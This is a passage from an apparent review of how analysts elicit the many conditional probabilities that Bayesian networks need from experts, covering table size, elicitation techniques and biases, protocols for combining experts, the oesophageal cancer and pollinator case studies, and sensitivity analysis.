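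Eliciting the probabilities for a large network is therefore feasible if no node has many parents. Thirty yes-or-no nodes with at most three parents each need no more than 240 numbers, while their joint distribution would need over a billion. A single yes-or-no node with ten yes-or-no parents needs more than four times as many numbers as those thirty nodes combined.

Some tables also contain identical rows, which the graph does not show. Suppose ten faults can each delay a train, but one of them, a closed line, makes it late whatever else happens. Half of the 1,024 rows then have the same distribution, so an expert has to give it only once. Wang and Druzdzel designed their software to let an expert fill in several identical rows together.

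### Which direction to ask in

Many early diagnostic programs stored knowledge in the direction they would use it, from evidence to hypothesis. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, had rules of the form "if this evidence, then that hypothesis", each with a number for how much the evidence should change belief in the hypothesis. Shachter and Heckerman (2013), in *A Backwards View for Assessment*, a 1986 conference paper, argue for the opposite direction, as Shenoy does, because hypotheses usually cause the evidence and people are more comfortable judging from cause to effect. They allow for exceptions such as car accidents, where the cause is plain and some injuries are hidden. In *Thinking Backward for Knowledge Acquisition* (1987), they propose that experts answer in their natural direction and let the computer reverse the arrows.

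Their case rests on table size as well as comfort, because nodes can inherit parents when an arrow is reversed, and the extra parents can make the tables larger. Consider a disease that causes five symptoms, which are conditionally independent given the disease. A network drawn from cause to effect needs 1 + 5 × 2 = 11 numbers. If the network is drawn from evidence to hypothesis, the symptoms come first, and they are dependent when it isn't known whether the patient has the disease. Each symptom then needs arrows from all the earlier ones, and the disease needs arrows from all five, which brings the total to 63 numbers.

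Shachter and Heckerman's own example has two diseases that arise independently. Congestive heart failure often enlarges the heart, which an X-ray can show. Nephrotic syndrome, a kidney disease, often makes the urine frothy. Both make the ankles swell. With arrows straight from the diseases to the three findings, the tables compare as follows:

| Node | Free numbers, cause to effect | Free numbers, evidence to hypothesis |
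|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 1 | 8 |
| Nephrotic syndrome | 1 | 8 |
| X-ray | 2 | 1 |
| Frothy urine | 2 | 1 |
| Swollen ankles | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 10 | 22 |

In the reversed graph, heart failure has all three findings as parents. Nephrotic syndrome has heart failure, the ankles and the urine as parents, because either disease could explain the swelling and evidence for one makes the other less likely. The expert would have to judge, for example, how many patients with heart failure, swollen ankles and clear urine also have nephrotic syndrome. Shachter and Heckerman call their reversed model, which also includes the enlarged heart and the protein in the urine, "intolerably confusing to assess".

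The physician's chain from disease to state to symptom needs five numbers in either direction, so reversal does not always add numbers. She still has a reason to prefer the causal direction, because its numbers are more stable. Suppose she moves to a clinic where 30% of suspected patients have the disease, up from 10%, and the disease behaves as before. She has to change only one number, and the computer raises the probability of the disease given the symptom from 19.5% to 48.3%. If she had stored her knowledge from symptom to disease, she would have to change all five.

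Reversing an arc can also turn a deterministic relationship into one that needs probabilities. Shachter and Heckerman give the example of a programming error that fully determines a program's faulty output. When the arc runs from error to output, the output is a deterministic node and needs no probabilities. If the arc is reversed, the analyst needs probabilities for the error given the output, because several errors could have produced the same output.

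The evidence that people judge more accurately from cause to effect is weaker. In *On the Value of Synthetic Judgments*, Burns and Pearl (1980) asked 107 undergraduates 24 yes-or-no questions, such as whether they had blue eyes and whether their mothers did. Burns and Pearl paid 58 graduate students to estimate proportions among these undergraduates. For each of 12 pairs of questions, half the graduate students estimated from cause to effect (what proportion of students with blue-eyed mothers have blue eyes) and half from effect to cause. Burns and Pearl used Bayes' rule to convert each set of estimates to the other direction, so they could compare both sets with the same true figure.

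The two sets were about equally accurate. Nine comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and six of these favoured the causal direction. Burns and Pearl were surprised, because they had expected the causal direction to do better. Their subjects judged everyday facts, so physicians might do better in one direction than the other. The study used only pairs of one cause and one effect, which need three numbers in either direction, so it does not weaken the argument about the size of the tables.

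*Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning* reports three experiments, one with medical professionals and two with undergraduates, in which people overlooked other possible causes when reasoning from cause to effect but not from effect to cause. A doctor estimating how often patients with heart failure have swollen ankles may therefore overlook those whose kidneys are also failing.

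Shachter and Heckerman's remedy is to add the other cause to the graph. Suppose the doctor says that swollen ankles occur in 60% of patients with heart failure alone and 90% of those who also have nephrotic syndrome. If 10% of patients have nephrotic syndrome, the computer calculates that 63% of all patients with heart failure have swollen ankles. The doctor has to answer more questions, but doesn't have to do the averaging in their head.

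The wording of a question has to make clear whether the analyst means the probability of A given B or of B given A. Pollatsek, Well, Konold and colleagues (1987), in *Understanding conditional probabilities*, asked people whether the first was larger than, smaller than or equal to the second. When the two differed, between about 25% and 80% of the answers were right, depending on the events.

Schum (2013), in *Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence*, follows the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore and draws arrows from evidence to hypothesis rather than from cause to effect, as in a diagram of whether Oliver Hatchett poisoned Moses Young. Colleagues have often chided him for this. He replies that Bayes' rule works equally well where one thing is relevant to another without causing it. But he also studies the force of evidence through likelihood ratios, which compare how probable the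 evidence would be if the hypothesis were true and if it were false. Those probabilities are conditional on the hypothesis, even when the arrows point from evidence to hypothesis.

### The number of questions and their difficulty

Drury and colleagues treat the number of probabilities and their complexity as two separate problems. Each new parent worsens both by multiplying the table's rows and adding a condition to every question. The physician can probably say how often patients with the pathological state show the symptom. If the symptom had ten parents, she would have to imagine a patient with ten specified characteristics, then change one and judge again. *Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures* (2025) notes that people without training in probability struggle with interactions among many factors.

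Most of those patients would also be very rare. Suppose that each of ten independent risk factors is present in 10% of patients. About 35% of patients have none of them, and the doctor will have seen many such people. But 848 of the 1,024 rows describe patients with four or more risk factors, who make up only 1.3% of all patients, so the doctor has little or no experience to draw on for most of the table.

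The expert can also face more questions than the table has free numbers. Instead of asking for probabilities directly, some analysts ask which of two states is more likely, and by how much. Bielza and colleagues point out that a row with $n$ states has $n-1$ free numbers but $n(n-1)/2$ pairs to compare. The treatment cost node would require ten comparisons per row, or 2,430 in all, to obtain 972 numbers.

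Large tables are hard even to read. Wang and Druzdzel found that existing programs made users scroll back and forth or set each parent's state by hand, which made it easy to leave some rows empty. They cite an earlier observation that people working with very large spreadsheets often got lost and drew maps on paper.

Researchers nevertheless tend to measure an expert's burden by counting the numbers the expert must supply. Blomaard and colleagues do so because no other measure covers all the different kinds of number involved. A count gives the same weight to a question about a common type of patient as to one about a combination that no doctor has ever seen. A method that halves the count may therefore save much more than half the effort if it removes the rows for the least familiar combinations, but it may save much less if the new questions are harder.

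## Asking experts for probabilities and what a whole model costs

Many published models depend on experts for their probabilities. In *Bayesian Networks in Environmental Risk Assessment* (2020), Kaikkonen, Parviainen and colleagues reviewed 72 studies of threats such as oil spills and invasive species. Drury and colleagues count 18 models in this field that used expert judgement alone and 41 that combined it with data, out of 69 that stated where their probabilities came from. For models of ecosystem services, such as pollination, the figures are 13 and 23 out of 44. Experts supplied at least some of the probabilities in more than four-fifths of these models in each field.

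An analyst can ask an expert for a probability directly or infer it from the expert's choices. For a whole model, she also has to decide how many experts to ask, how to combine their answers, and how much time to spend on each probability.

### Asking for one probability

*Probability Elicitation for Belief Networks* (Renooij, 2001) describes the main techniques. The fastest is a probability scale, a line from 0 to 100 on which the expert marks her answer and the analyst measures the mark's position. Experts find the scale easy to understand, and many prefer marking a line to writing down a number, because a number suggests more precision than they feel they have. But people tend to favour the middle of the line, and if they put several answers on one line, they space the marks out neatly. For rare events, Renooij suggests asking for odds instead, because the line is too coarse to show the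 difference between one chance in 1,000 and one in 10,000.

Lotteries avoid asking for a number at all. Suppose a doctor can either accept a sum of money or enter a lottery that pays \$10,000 if a patient's tumour is longer than 6 cm and \$1 if it is not. The analyst varies the sum until the doctor has no preference. If that happens at $x$ dollars, and $p$ is the doctor's probability of a long tumour, then

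$$x=10{,}000\,p+1\times(1-p).$$

An answer of \$3,000 gives a probability of 30%. But a doctor who dislikes risk might accept \$2,000 instead, and the formula would then give 20% even though his opinion of the tumour is the same.

A comparison of two lotteries, like the earlier one between rain and an urn of coloured balls, removes this problem. In Renooij's example, one lottery pays a two-week holiday if the tumour is longer than 6 cm and a chocolate bar otherwise. The other pays the same prizes, but the analyst sets the chance $q$ of the holiday. If the holiday is worth $V$ to the doctor and the chocolate $v$, he is indifferent when

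$$pV+(1-p)v=qV+(1-q)v.$$

This simplifies to $(p-q)(V-v)=0$, so $p=q$ as long as he prefers one prize to the other, and the analyst doesn't need to know how strong that preference is.

The probability wheel works the same way, with a spinning pointer in place of the second lottery. The analyst enlarges or shrinks a red sector until the doctor thinks the pointer is as likely to land on red as the tumour is to be long. Some experts notice that the red share of the wheel is the probability and estimate it directly, which turns the wheel back into a probability scale.

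All these indirect methods are slow. If each choice halves the remaining range, it takes five choices to narrow a probability to a range of about three percentage points, so a model with 1,000 probabilities would take 5,000.

The wording of the question matters too. An analyst can write a conditional probability in mathematical notation, but people new to the notation confuse P(A | B) with P(B | A). She can instead ask the expert to imagine 100 patients with certain characteristics and say how many would have a particular symptom, or describe one patient and ask how likely the symptom is.

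Experts can also answer in words. Physicians tend to talk about uncertainty this way, and words suit a vague opinion, but different people mean different things by "probable". Renooij and the psychologist Cilia Witteman developed a scale that has both words and numbers. They asked people which expressions they commonly used and kept the seven most frequent. A second group ranked these, and their rankings largely agreed. A third group compared the expressions in pairs, which gave the distances between them. With "impossible" at 0 and "certain" at 100, the others were at about 15 (improbable), 25 (uncertain), 50 (fifty-fifty), 75 (expected) and 85 (probable). In a fourth study, people made the same decisions whether they got the information in words or in numbers.

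The probability an expert gives can depend on how the question is asked. Werner, Bedford and colleagues (2017), in *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling*, note that some of the earliest research on elicitation, published in 1975, found large differences between answers to direct and indirect questions. They add that the evidence on which kind of question works better for conditional probabilities is thin and often conflicting.

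### Errors in experts' answers

Experts can give wrong probabilities because they lack knowledge, but they can also make errors that psychologists can predict. Renooij traces many of these errors to rules of thumb that people use without noticing.

One shortcut is to judge how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind. Newspapers report plane crashes more prominently than car crashes, so people overestimate how often planes crash and underestimate how often cars do. Another is anchoring, in which a person starts from an initial number and adjusts it too little. An expert who has just said 60% for one row of a probability table may stay too close to 60% for the next.

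People also judge by resemblance. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told subjects that a man called Dick came from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. They described him as able, motivated and well liked, which fits either job. The right probability that he was an engineer was therefore 30%, but the median answer was 50%, an error called base-rate neglect. A physician who made the same error with Shenoy's patients would ignore how rare the pathological state is. She would compare only the 70% and 20% chances of the symptom, and put the chance of the state at 78% instead of 49%. Asking her for the separate probabilities and leaving Bayes' rule to the computer prevents this error, although she could still get the base rate wrong.

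Tversky and Kahneman also described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had been concerned about discrimination. Most people thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When researchers asked how many of 100 people like Linda would fit each description, most people gave a smaller number for feminist bank tellers. Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage concluded that many such errors come from the form of the question, and that phrasing it in frequencies reduces them.

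Incoherent answers like these break the rules of probability, so an analyst can detect them without knowing the true probabilities. The most common case in a large table is a row that does not add up to 100%. If an expert gives 50%, 30%, 20% and 10% for four states, the total is 110%. The analyst can ask her to revise her answers or divide each number by 1.1. Renooij recommends asking for the probability of an event and of its opposite to catch overestimates, but this adds questions about probabilities that could be calculated from the other answers.

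Overconfidence is harder to detect. An overconfident expert gives probabilities that are too high for likely events and too low for unlikely ones. She might be right only 80% of the time when she says she is 95% sure. According to Renooij, the problem is worst near 0 and 100%. Detecting overconfidence requires a record of outcomes, but nobody directly observes many of the quantities in a medical model.

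Even with a record of an expert's past forecasts, the analyst has to allow for chance. Werner and colleagues explain that an expert is well calibrated if the outcomes look like random draws from the probabilities she gave. If a well-calibrated expert gives each of 100 unrelated events a 70% chance, usually between 61 and 79 of them will happen, so a count of 66 would be no reason to doubt her.

Some bias comes from experts' motives. An expert may give careful answers because he thinks his job depends on the project, or confident ones because he feels that an expert ought to be sure. Renooij advises telling him that the analyst wants an honest opinion, not a promise. She also recommends training experts on events whose frequencies are known so they can see their own mistakes, although too many mistakes may discourage them.

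### Combining several experts

Asking more than one expert brings in more knowledge, but a group can defer to its most senior or forceful member. Several protocols are designed to keep the benefit of a group while avoiding this deference.

In the Delphi method, experts answer separately and anonymously. They see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over further rounds. The analyst then averages the final answers, giving each expert equal weight. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a facilitator instead leads a discussion and encourages the experts towards a consensus. As Drury and colleagues describe it, the experts give estimates only after they have talked, and can change the combined result until everyone is satisfied with it.

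Roger Cooke's Classical Model gives more weight to experts who do well on calibration questions, to which the analyst knows the answers and the experts do not. Experts give a range for each answer, and their weight depends on how well calibrated and how informative their ranges are. Both are necessary, since an expert could avoid ever being wrong by always answering "between 0 and 100%", which would give the analyst no useful information.

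Scoring such a test is less simple than it looks. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not, so a low score is good. It rewards honesty. An expert who believes 70% but states $r$ expects a score of

$$0.7(1-r)^2+0.3r^2,$$

which is lowest at $r=0.7$. But an average of such scores mixes calibration with the ability to tell events apart. Suppose that half of a set of events happen. Ann says 60% before each event that happens and 40% before each that does not, while Bob says 50% every time. Bob is perfectly calibrated and Ann is not, yet her average score is 0.16 and his is 0.25. Werner and colleagues, who include Cooke, therefore advise against weighting experts by adding up scores for individual questions.

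The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) borrows from all three. Each expert studies the background material and gives a private estimate. The group then discusses the anonymous results, each expert gives a second private estimate, and the analyst combines the second estimates mathematically. Experts give the lowest plausible value first, then the highest, and their best estimate last, so that they do not anchor on it. They can still disagree at the end.

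These protocols reduce the influence of a dominant colleague, and a facilitator can clear up misunderstandings. Drury and colleagues point out that the protocols do not reduce the number of rows. Each protocol also adds work for every row the experts fill.

### The oesophageal cancer study

The Netherlands Cancer Institute treated about 80 patients a year for cancer of the oesophagus, the tube between throat and stomach. Doctors chose treatments using a standard protocol that considered only a few factors, and about one patient in four developed complications of varying seriousness. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2013; first presented in 1999) describes an attempt to build an influence diagram that would choose a treatment for each patient. Two of the institute's cancer specialists supplied the medical knowledge and co-wrote the paper.

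The diagram had one decision node and over 70 chance nodes, which needed almost 3,000 probabilities. Building the graph took about two years. To find the arrows, the analysts asked questions such as "What could cause this effect?" According to the 1999 paper, they held a two-hour interview every two or three weeks, which comes to between 70 and 104 hours. *Probabilities for a probabilistic network* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2002) gives a fuller account of the project but mentions only 11 interviews of two to four hours, or 22 to 44 hours, and puts the whole model at more than 4,000 probabilities.

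The analysts expected to find many of the probabilities in medical papers, which were full of percentages, but hardly any were usable. A paper might report how often a symptom occurred in patients with a condition but not how often it occurred in patients without it. Other figures gave the reverse of the probability the model needed. For example, knowing that 70% of patients with the cancer smoke is not enough to work out how likely a smoker is to get it. No papers gave probabilities for stages of the disease that doctors cannot observe, and many described patients unlike those in the Netherlands. The institute's records covered too few patients to estimate thousands of probabilities, so the analysts kept the records for testing the model.

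The analysts therefore had to rely on the two specialists, who had little experience of expressing their knowledge as numbers. They first gave the specialists a plain scale marked 0, 50 and 100. The specialists had to mark all the probabilities in a row of the table on the same line, for example the chances that a patient with a given tumour could swallow solid food, puréed food, only liquids or nothing. They complained that the scale gave them "very little to go by", and they tended to spread their marks evenly. The questions were in mathematical notation, which still confused the specialists after several interviews.

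Asking for frequencies didn't work because the disease is rare in the Netherlands. The specialists couldn't picture 100 patients who all had a polypoid tumour (one that grows out from the wall) that encircled the oesophagus and was more than 10 cm long. Using lotteries failed because the bets were hard to imagine and sometimes unethical, such as winning a holiday if a patient dies. Lotteries also took too long to use for thousands of probabilities. Van der Gaag and her colleagues tried these methods on and off for more than a year without success.

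They then designed their own method. Each question described a patient in words, such as someone whose tumour was polypoid and shorter than 5 cm, and asked how likely it was that the tumour had grown into the muscle layer of the wall but no further. A vertical line beside the text was marked with the seven expressions and seven numbers from Renooij and Witteman's research. All the questions for one row were grouped together on sheets that the specialists could spread out on a table. The specialists answered the easiest questions first and divided what was left of the 100% among the others.

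The two specialists worked together and corrected each other before marking the scale. They used words when they were unsure and numbers when they knew a type of patient well, and they used numbers increasingly in later interviews. Having both words and numbers on the scale prevented at least one misunderstanding. Cancer doctors rarely tell a patient that something is impossible, so the specialists used "improbable" for chances of 5% or less, while the scale placed the word at about 15%. An analyst who had collected only words and used the scale's value would have entered a probability at least three times too high.

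At first the team asked only for the probabilities in the part of the diagram used to determine how far the cancer has spread. The specialists gave 150 to 200 probabilities an hour and finished about 1,000 in two months. In the evaluation afterwards, they said the method was much easier than any the team had tried with them before. But by then they had over a year of practice with probabilities and were judging a method in their own paper, which makes the comparison less reliable.

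### How many hours the numbers took

Specialists who give 150 to 200 probabilities an hour need 5 to 7 hours to give 1,000. The 2002 paper reports five interviews of about two hours each, so the specialists also spent three hours or more on explanations and other matters. The analysts needed about ten hours to write the questions before each interview and two to five hours to process the answers afterwards. Over the five interviews, they spent 60 to 75 hours on this desk work, compared with the specialists' 5 to 7 hours of answering.

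The count of 1,000 is also high. In the 2002 paper, van der Gaag and colleagues give the exact figure as 900 entries in 267 rows. Each row must sum to 1, so its last entry follows from the others, which leaves 633 free numbers. A medical rule fixes the 144 entries for one deterministic node, the stage of the cancer. The specialists also volunteered percentage differences between rows, from which the analysts computed another 241 entries. That left a little over 500 entries for the specialists to judge one at a time.

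Many of those judgements were probably quick. Of the 900 entries, 312 were 0 and 100 were 1, and even without the deterministic node, more than a third were 0 or 1. A specialist can quickly say that something is impossible, but under Bayes' rule no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero. The specialists said they never wanted to express chances very close to 0 or 100%, and the scale had no marks there, so a chance of 1% may well have been entered in the model as 0.

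The analysts worried that the printed marks had drawn the specialists toward the marked values. Six of the seven marked values were among the ten most common direct answers. But excluding 0% and 100%, only about 20% of direct answers fell exactly on a mark. That share is weak evidence that the marks influenced the answers, because the specialists mostly rounded to the nearest 5%, and the five middle marks make up 26% of the multiples of 5 between 0 and 100. The specialists had also asked for an extra mark at 40%, but they gave that value only seven times.

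By either account of the interviews, drawing the graph took at least twice as many hours with the specialists as the ten that produced the first 900 entries. This complicates the usual view that the numbers take the most effort, but the hours spent on the graph covered the whole diagram, and the ten hours came after a year of failed attempts. The analysts still described the graph as relatively straightforward and the numbers as the hardest part of the work.

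### Checking the model against patients

van der Gaag and colleagues tested the 40-node part of the model on patients whose stage was in the institute's records. There are six stages, from I to IVB. For each of 155 patients, they entered the test results and took the stage that the model considered most likely. It matched the recorded stage for 94 patients, or 61%. The model did worst on the most advanced cancers, giving a different stage for about 70% of the patients at IVB. Without those patients, it was right for 68%.

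The 2002 paper describes two more evaluations of the model, on 156 patients. In the first, the model was right for 80 of them, or 51%. The specialists then checked the records and found that 10 patients had the wrong stage on file. For others, the file combined a stage found during surgery with test results from before it. Doctors had also noted that a cancer had spread to certain lymph nodes without saying which test had shown this, and the model could not use a finding without a test. The team corrected the records, added three nodes to the model for missing tests and ran it again. This time it was right for 132 patients, or 85%.

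The team chose the changes after seeing how the model had failed and tested them on the same patients, so the 85% is not an independent result. They did check every record, including those of patients the model had staged correctly, which makes the corrections less one-sided. But they also entered some facts that had no recorded test as results of the new test nodes, so the second run had more information than the first. A fair figure would have to come from patients whose records were not used to make the corrections.

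The team also compared the specialists' answers with the records. They could estimate 368 of the 900 probabilities from the data, and calculated a 95% confidence interval for each. The intervals were wide, averaging 25 percentage points, but only 250 of the specialists' answers (68%) fell inside them. About 95% should have done so if the answers had been exactly right and the records a fair sample. However, the formula for the intervals is unreliable for proportions near 0% or 100%. If none of five patients had a certain feature, it gives an interval from 0 to 0, so a specialist who said 5% would count as wrong. The records were also old, dating from 1978 to 1985, and came from the specialists' own hospital.

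These tests covered only the staging of the cancer. The team had started the diagram to help choose treatments, but the specialists had not yet supplied the probabilities for the effects and complications of treatment. Staging 85% of patients correctly does not show whether the model would recommend good treatments.

### Ten experts and sixteen numbers

The British pollinator model had far fewer probabilities but used a more elaborate procedure. In *Assessment of the response of pollinator abundance to environmental pressures*, Barons, Hanea and colleagues (2018) wanted to know how weather, habitat and disease together affect bees and hover flies. Testing every combination in an experiment would have been too expensive, so they invited experts to a workshop and followed the IDEA protocol.

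The questions had to be clarified before anyone could answer them, and one expert came a day early to help. At the workshop, the group agreed that honey bee abundance counted as "good" if beekeepers lost no more than 30% of colonies over the winter. An environment was "supportive" if at least 15% of the land was semi-natural. Weather was "average" if the number of rainy days, the hours of sunshine and the mean temperature all fell within set ranges. For disease, the experts used as the threshold the level of varroa, a parasitic mite, at which British beekeepers are advised to treat a hive.

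With two states for each parent, the model needed eight free numbers for honey bees. Wild bees and hover flies needed four each because disease was not a parent of those nodes. The total is 16, though Blomaard and colleagues count both entries in every row and get 32. Each expert twice gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate for each free number. For ten experts, that makes 16 × 3 × 2 × 10 = 960 answers.

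Discussion changed some opinions considerably. On one question, an expert's range narrowed from 90 percentage points to 20. Another expert's new range did not overlap the old one, while a third gave a narrow range and kept it. Narrower ranges are useful only if they still contain the true value, which nobody could check here.

Barons and colleagues tried to find out which experts to trust most. They based calibration questions on scientific papers that journals had accepted but not yet published, so that nobody could look up the answers. Suitable papers were very hard to find, and the experts who joined the Skype discussion felt unable to answer three of the questions with any confidence. The scores did not differ significantly between experts, so the analysts gave everyone equal weight. Equal weighting was reasonable, but the calibration questions were so unlike the real ones that the scores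 may not have distinguished good judges from poor ones.

In a supportive environment with average weather, the experts put the chance of good honey bee abundance at 77% if beekeepers control varroa well and 27% if they do not. The plausible ranges from their combined answers were wide, at 57–89% and 16–45%, but they do not overlap, so the conclusion that varroa matters is fairly safe. Unusual weather lowers the 77% to 52%, with a range of 29–76%, which overlaps a good deal with the range for average weather.

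Barons and colleagues list as a limitation of their study that the parent variables in their model had only two states. They also left out pesticides and climate change, which they knew to be important.

### What to count as cost

Barons, Mascaro and Hanea (2021), in *Balancing the Elicitation Burden and the Richness of Expert Input*, report that the pollinator elicitation took two days in total, including a one-day workshop and some online meetings. They compare it with a study of household food security in the Australian state of Victoria. The main probability table in that study had 12 rows and four states for the child variable, so it needed 36 free probabilities. Five experts went through the IDEA protocol for all 48 entries and answered 20 calibration questions, which also took two days.

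The table below compares these projects with the staging part of the oesophagus model. It leaves out calibration questions and counts two eight-hour days for every expert in the two IDEA studies, which probably overstates the time they spent.

| | Oesophagus | Food security | Pollinators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2, answering together | 5 | 10 |
| Free numbers | 633 | 36 | 16 |
| Answers the experts gave | 659 | 1,440 | 960 |
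| Experts' hours, all together | 20 | 80 | 160 |
| Experts' time per free number | 2 minutes | 2.2 hours | 10 hours |

Each free number in the pollinator model took about 300 times as much expert time as one in the oesophagus model. The difference would still be very large if the online meetings had taken no time. Some of the extra time produced information that the Dutch oesophagus study did not collect. The pollinator experts gave ranges as well as estimates, and they answered privately, so their answers show how far they disagreed. The two cancer specialists agreed on each answer before marking it, so the numbers do not show where they had differed.

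The number of answers is a poor predictor of how many hours experts spend. The food security panel gave 50% more answers than the pollinator panel in half the expert time. Much of the time in such a study goes into travelling to a workshop, agreeing on definitions and learning the procedure, which takes nearly as long for 16 numbers as for 36. Beyond this fixed time, the model's size matters more. If ten experts used the IDEA protocol for all 633 numbers in the oesophagus model, each would give 3,798 answers. At the Dutch experts' pace, that would take 19 to 25 hours. Discussing each number for five minutes would add 53 hours, for a total of about two working weeks per expert.

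A larger panel mainly takes more expert time, since the analyst writes the questions only once, however many people answer them. Renooij cites research suggesting that about three experts is the best number, and prefers people who helped to draw the graph because they already know what each node means. At two working weeks per expert, a panel of three would take six weeks of expert time, compared with twenty for a panel of ten.

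Experts also get tired. Renooij repeats advice to keep sessions under an hour, because they demand more of the expert than of the analyst, but the Dutch interviews lasted two hours. Barons and colleagues distinguish the time an elicitation takes from the mental effort, which depends on the person. For example, an economist may easily describe a probability distribution that a beekeeper would find confusing. A long series of questions tires everyone, even if each is easy, and tired experts can become inconsistent or stop judging altogether. In one project that Barons and colleagues describe, software filled in a first draft of each table for experts to correct. The experts made few changes, partly because they had so many tables left to check and partly because they had no strong opinions about some of the relationships.

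A simpler procedure avoids some of this work. For a model of threats to polar bears, eight experts passed around a spreadsheet until they agreed on the probability tables for 21 nodes. They answered no calibration questions and gave no private estimates. Blomaard and colleagues, who describe the project, had only the final set of numbers to work with. Such a procedure leaves no record of disagreement and makes it easy for an influential expert to prevail.

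Official British guidance on analysis, which Drury and colleagues quote, warns that "formal expert elicitation is costly in time and resource". It recommends starting with rough estimates from less formal methods and saving the full procedure for the quantities that matter most. Van der Gaag and her colleagues planned to do the same, and told their specialists at the first interview that rough answers would do for now.

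## How exact the probabilities need to be

Decision analysts argue for accepting rough answers because a probability in an influence diagram matters only insofar as it helps determine a decision. Most table entries can change a good deal without changing that decision, and a computer can find the few that cannot. Experts can therefore give quick estimates for the whole diagram, and analysts can save careful elicitation for those few entries. *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder* (2013), a paper about a program for diagnosing lymph node diseases, treats it as normal for extra precision to eventually stop affecting the decisions in a decision problem.

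If this were true everywhere, it would make large diagrams far cheaper to build. Shenoy's physician is already a partial exception.

### When the physician's advice changes

The runner-up to the best policy for Shenoy's physician is to treat nobody, and the two policies differ only for patients with the symptom. Of all the patients she suspects, 8% have both the disease and the pathological state, and treating one of them raises the utility from 0 to 10. Another 13.5% have only the state (a gain of 4), 2% have only the disease (a gain of 7) and 76.5% have neither (a loss of 6). Let $a$ be the probability of the symptom in patients with the state, and $b$ its probability in patients without it. Treating patients with the symptom, instead of nobody, then changes the expected utility by

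$$a(0.080\times10+0.135\times4)-b(0.765\times6-0.020\times7)=1.34a-4.45b.$$

With $a=0.70$ and $b=0.20$, this is 0.938 − 0.890 = 0.048. She should treat as long as the result is positive. If only $b$ changes, the result turns negative when $b$ rises above 0.938/4.45 = 0.211. If only $a$ changes, it turns negative when $a$ falls below 0.890/1.34 = 0.664. If only the probability $p$ of the disease changes, the same sum comes to $6.48p-0.60$, which is negative below 0.093. The other two entries have thresholds too:

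| Entry | Shenoy's value | Advice stays the same between |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | 0.10 | 0.093 and 0.526 |
| State, given disease | 0.80 | 0.714 and 1 |
| State, given no disease | 0.15 | 0.137 and 0.735 |
| Symptom, given state | 0.70 | 0.664 and 1 |
| Symptom, given no state | 0.20 | 0 and 0.211 |

All five entries can move a long way in one direction without changing the best decision, but none can move more than nine percentage points in the other. The margins are narrow because the physician is close to indifferent between treating and not treating patients with the symptom. Treatment is better for these patients if their probability of having the state is above 47.6%, and it is 48.9%.

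If an error moves a probability just past a threshold, the decision changes but expected utility barely falls, because the two policies are equally good at the threshold. Suppose the physician believes that $b$ is 0.20 when it is really 0.25. She treats patients with the symptom, although she should treat nobody. This changes her expected utility by 0.938 − 4.45 × 0.25 = −0.17, from 7.94 to 7.77.

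This loss is equivalent to a fall of 1.7 percentage points in the chance of getting the best outcome rather than the worst. Expressing it as a 2% loss of utility means little, because the zero on a utility scale is arbitrary. The loss is small, but it is more than three times the 0.048 that seeing the symptom was supposed to add, so she would have done better to ignore the symptom. The loss grows with the error, and would be 0.84 if $b$ were really 0.40.

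### Varying one number at a time

The table above is the result of a one-way sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst varies one entry, keeps the others fixed and watches the result. The mathematics is simple even in a large network. A given entry $x$ occurs at most once in the product that gives the probability of a complete state of affairs, as $x$ or as $1-x$, so the probability of any event is a linear function of $x$. A conditional probability is one such probability divided by another, and therefore has the form

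$$f(x)=\frac{\alpha x+\beta}{\gamma x+\delta}.$$

For the physician, let $x$ be the probability of the symptom in patients without the state. The probability of the state in a patient with the symptom is then

$$P(\text{state}\mid\text{symptom})=\frac{0.1505}{0.1505+0.785x}.$$

At $x=0.20$ this gives 48.9%, and an error of one percentage point in $x$ moves the answer by about 1.2 points. The same error has a larger effect when $x$ is small. It would move the answer by about 3.3 points at $x=0.05$, but by only half a point at $x=0.40$.

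When analysts change one entry in a row of more than two, they have to change the others as well, and they usually keep those in the same proportion to each other. If the first entry in a row of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 rises to 0.8, the other two become 0.15 and 0.05.

A computer can find all four constants by solving the network for only three values of $x$, because dividing the constants by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged, so only three are unknown. *Sensitivity analysis* (Coupé, van der Gaag and Habbema, 2000) gives the savings for ALARM, a network of 37 nodes for monitoring patients. Trying 11 values for each of its 571 numbers would take 6,281 computations. For a typical patient, the graph alone shows that only 54 of the numbers can affect the probability of interest, so three computations for each would take 162.

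Finding the influential numbers therefore takes little effort, but there may still be many of them. The next table combines figures for three medical networks from Coupé and colleagues with figures for the oesophageal cancer network from *Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks* (van der Gaag and Renooij, 2013), which was first presented in 2001.

| Network | Numbers that can affect the result, before any observations | With a patient's observations |
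|---|---|---|
| ALARM | 0.5% | 9% |
| Wilson's disease | 4% | 20% |
| Heart defect in children | 19% | 61% |
| Oesophageal cancer | 22% | up to 89% |

Entering a patient's symptoms and test results makes more of the probabilities relevant, and which ones are relevant varies by patient. An analyst who examines the network only before entering observations will miss most of the probabilities that matter in use.

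### Refining only the numbers that matter

Coupé and colleagues propose building the analysis into the elicitation. Experts first give quick estimates for all the numbers, each with a plausible interval that is too wide rather than too narrow. The analyst varies every estimate within its interval and identifies those that change the result most. She then checks whether a better source exists for each of these, such as a panel of experts or a more careful method, and whether the improvement would be worth its cost. After refining the numbers that pass both checks, she runs the analysis again, because the new values may have made other entries important. She stops when the network performs well enough, when more work would cost more than it is worth, or when nobody can provide better numbers. Renooij adds that experts may be less nervous about their first estimates if the analyst explains this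 procedure to them.

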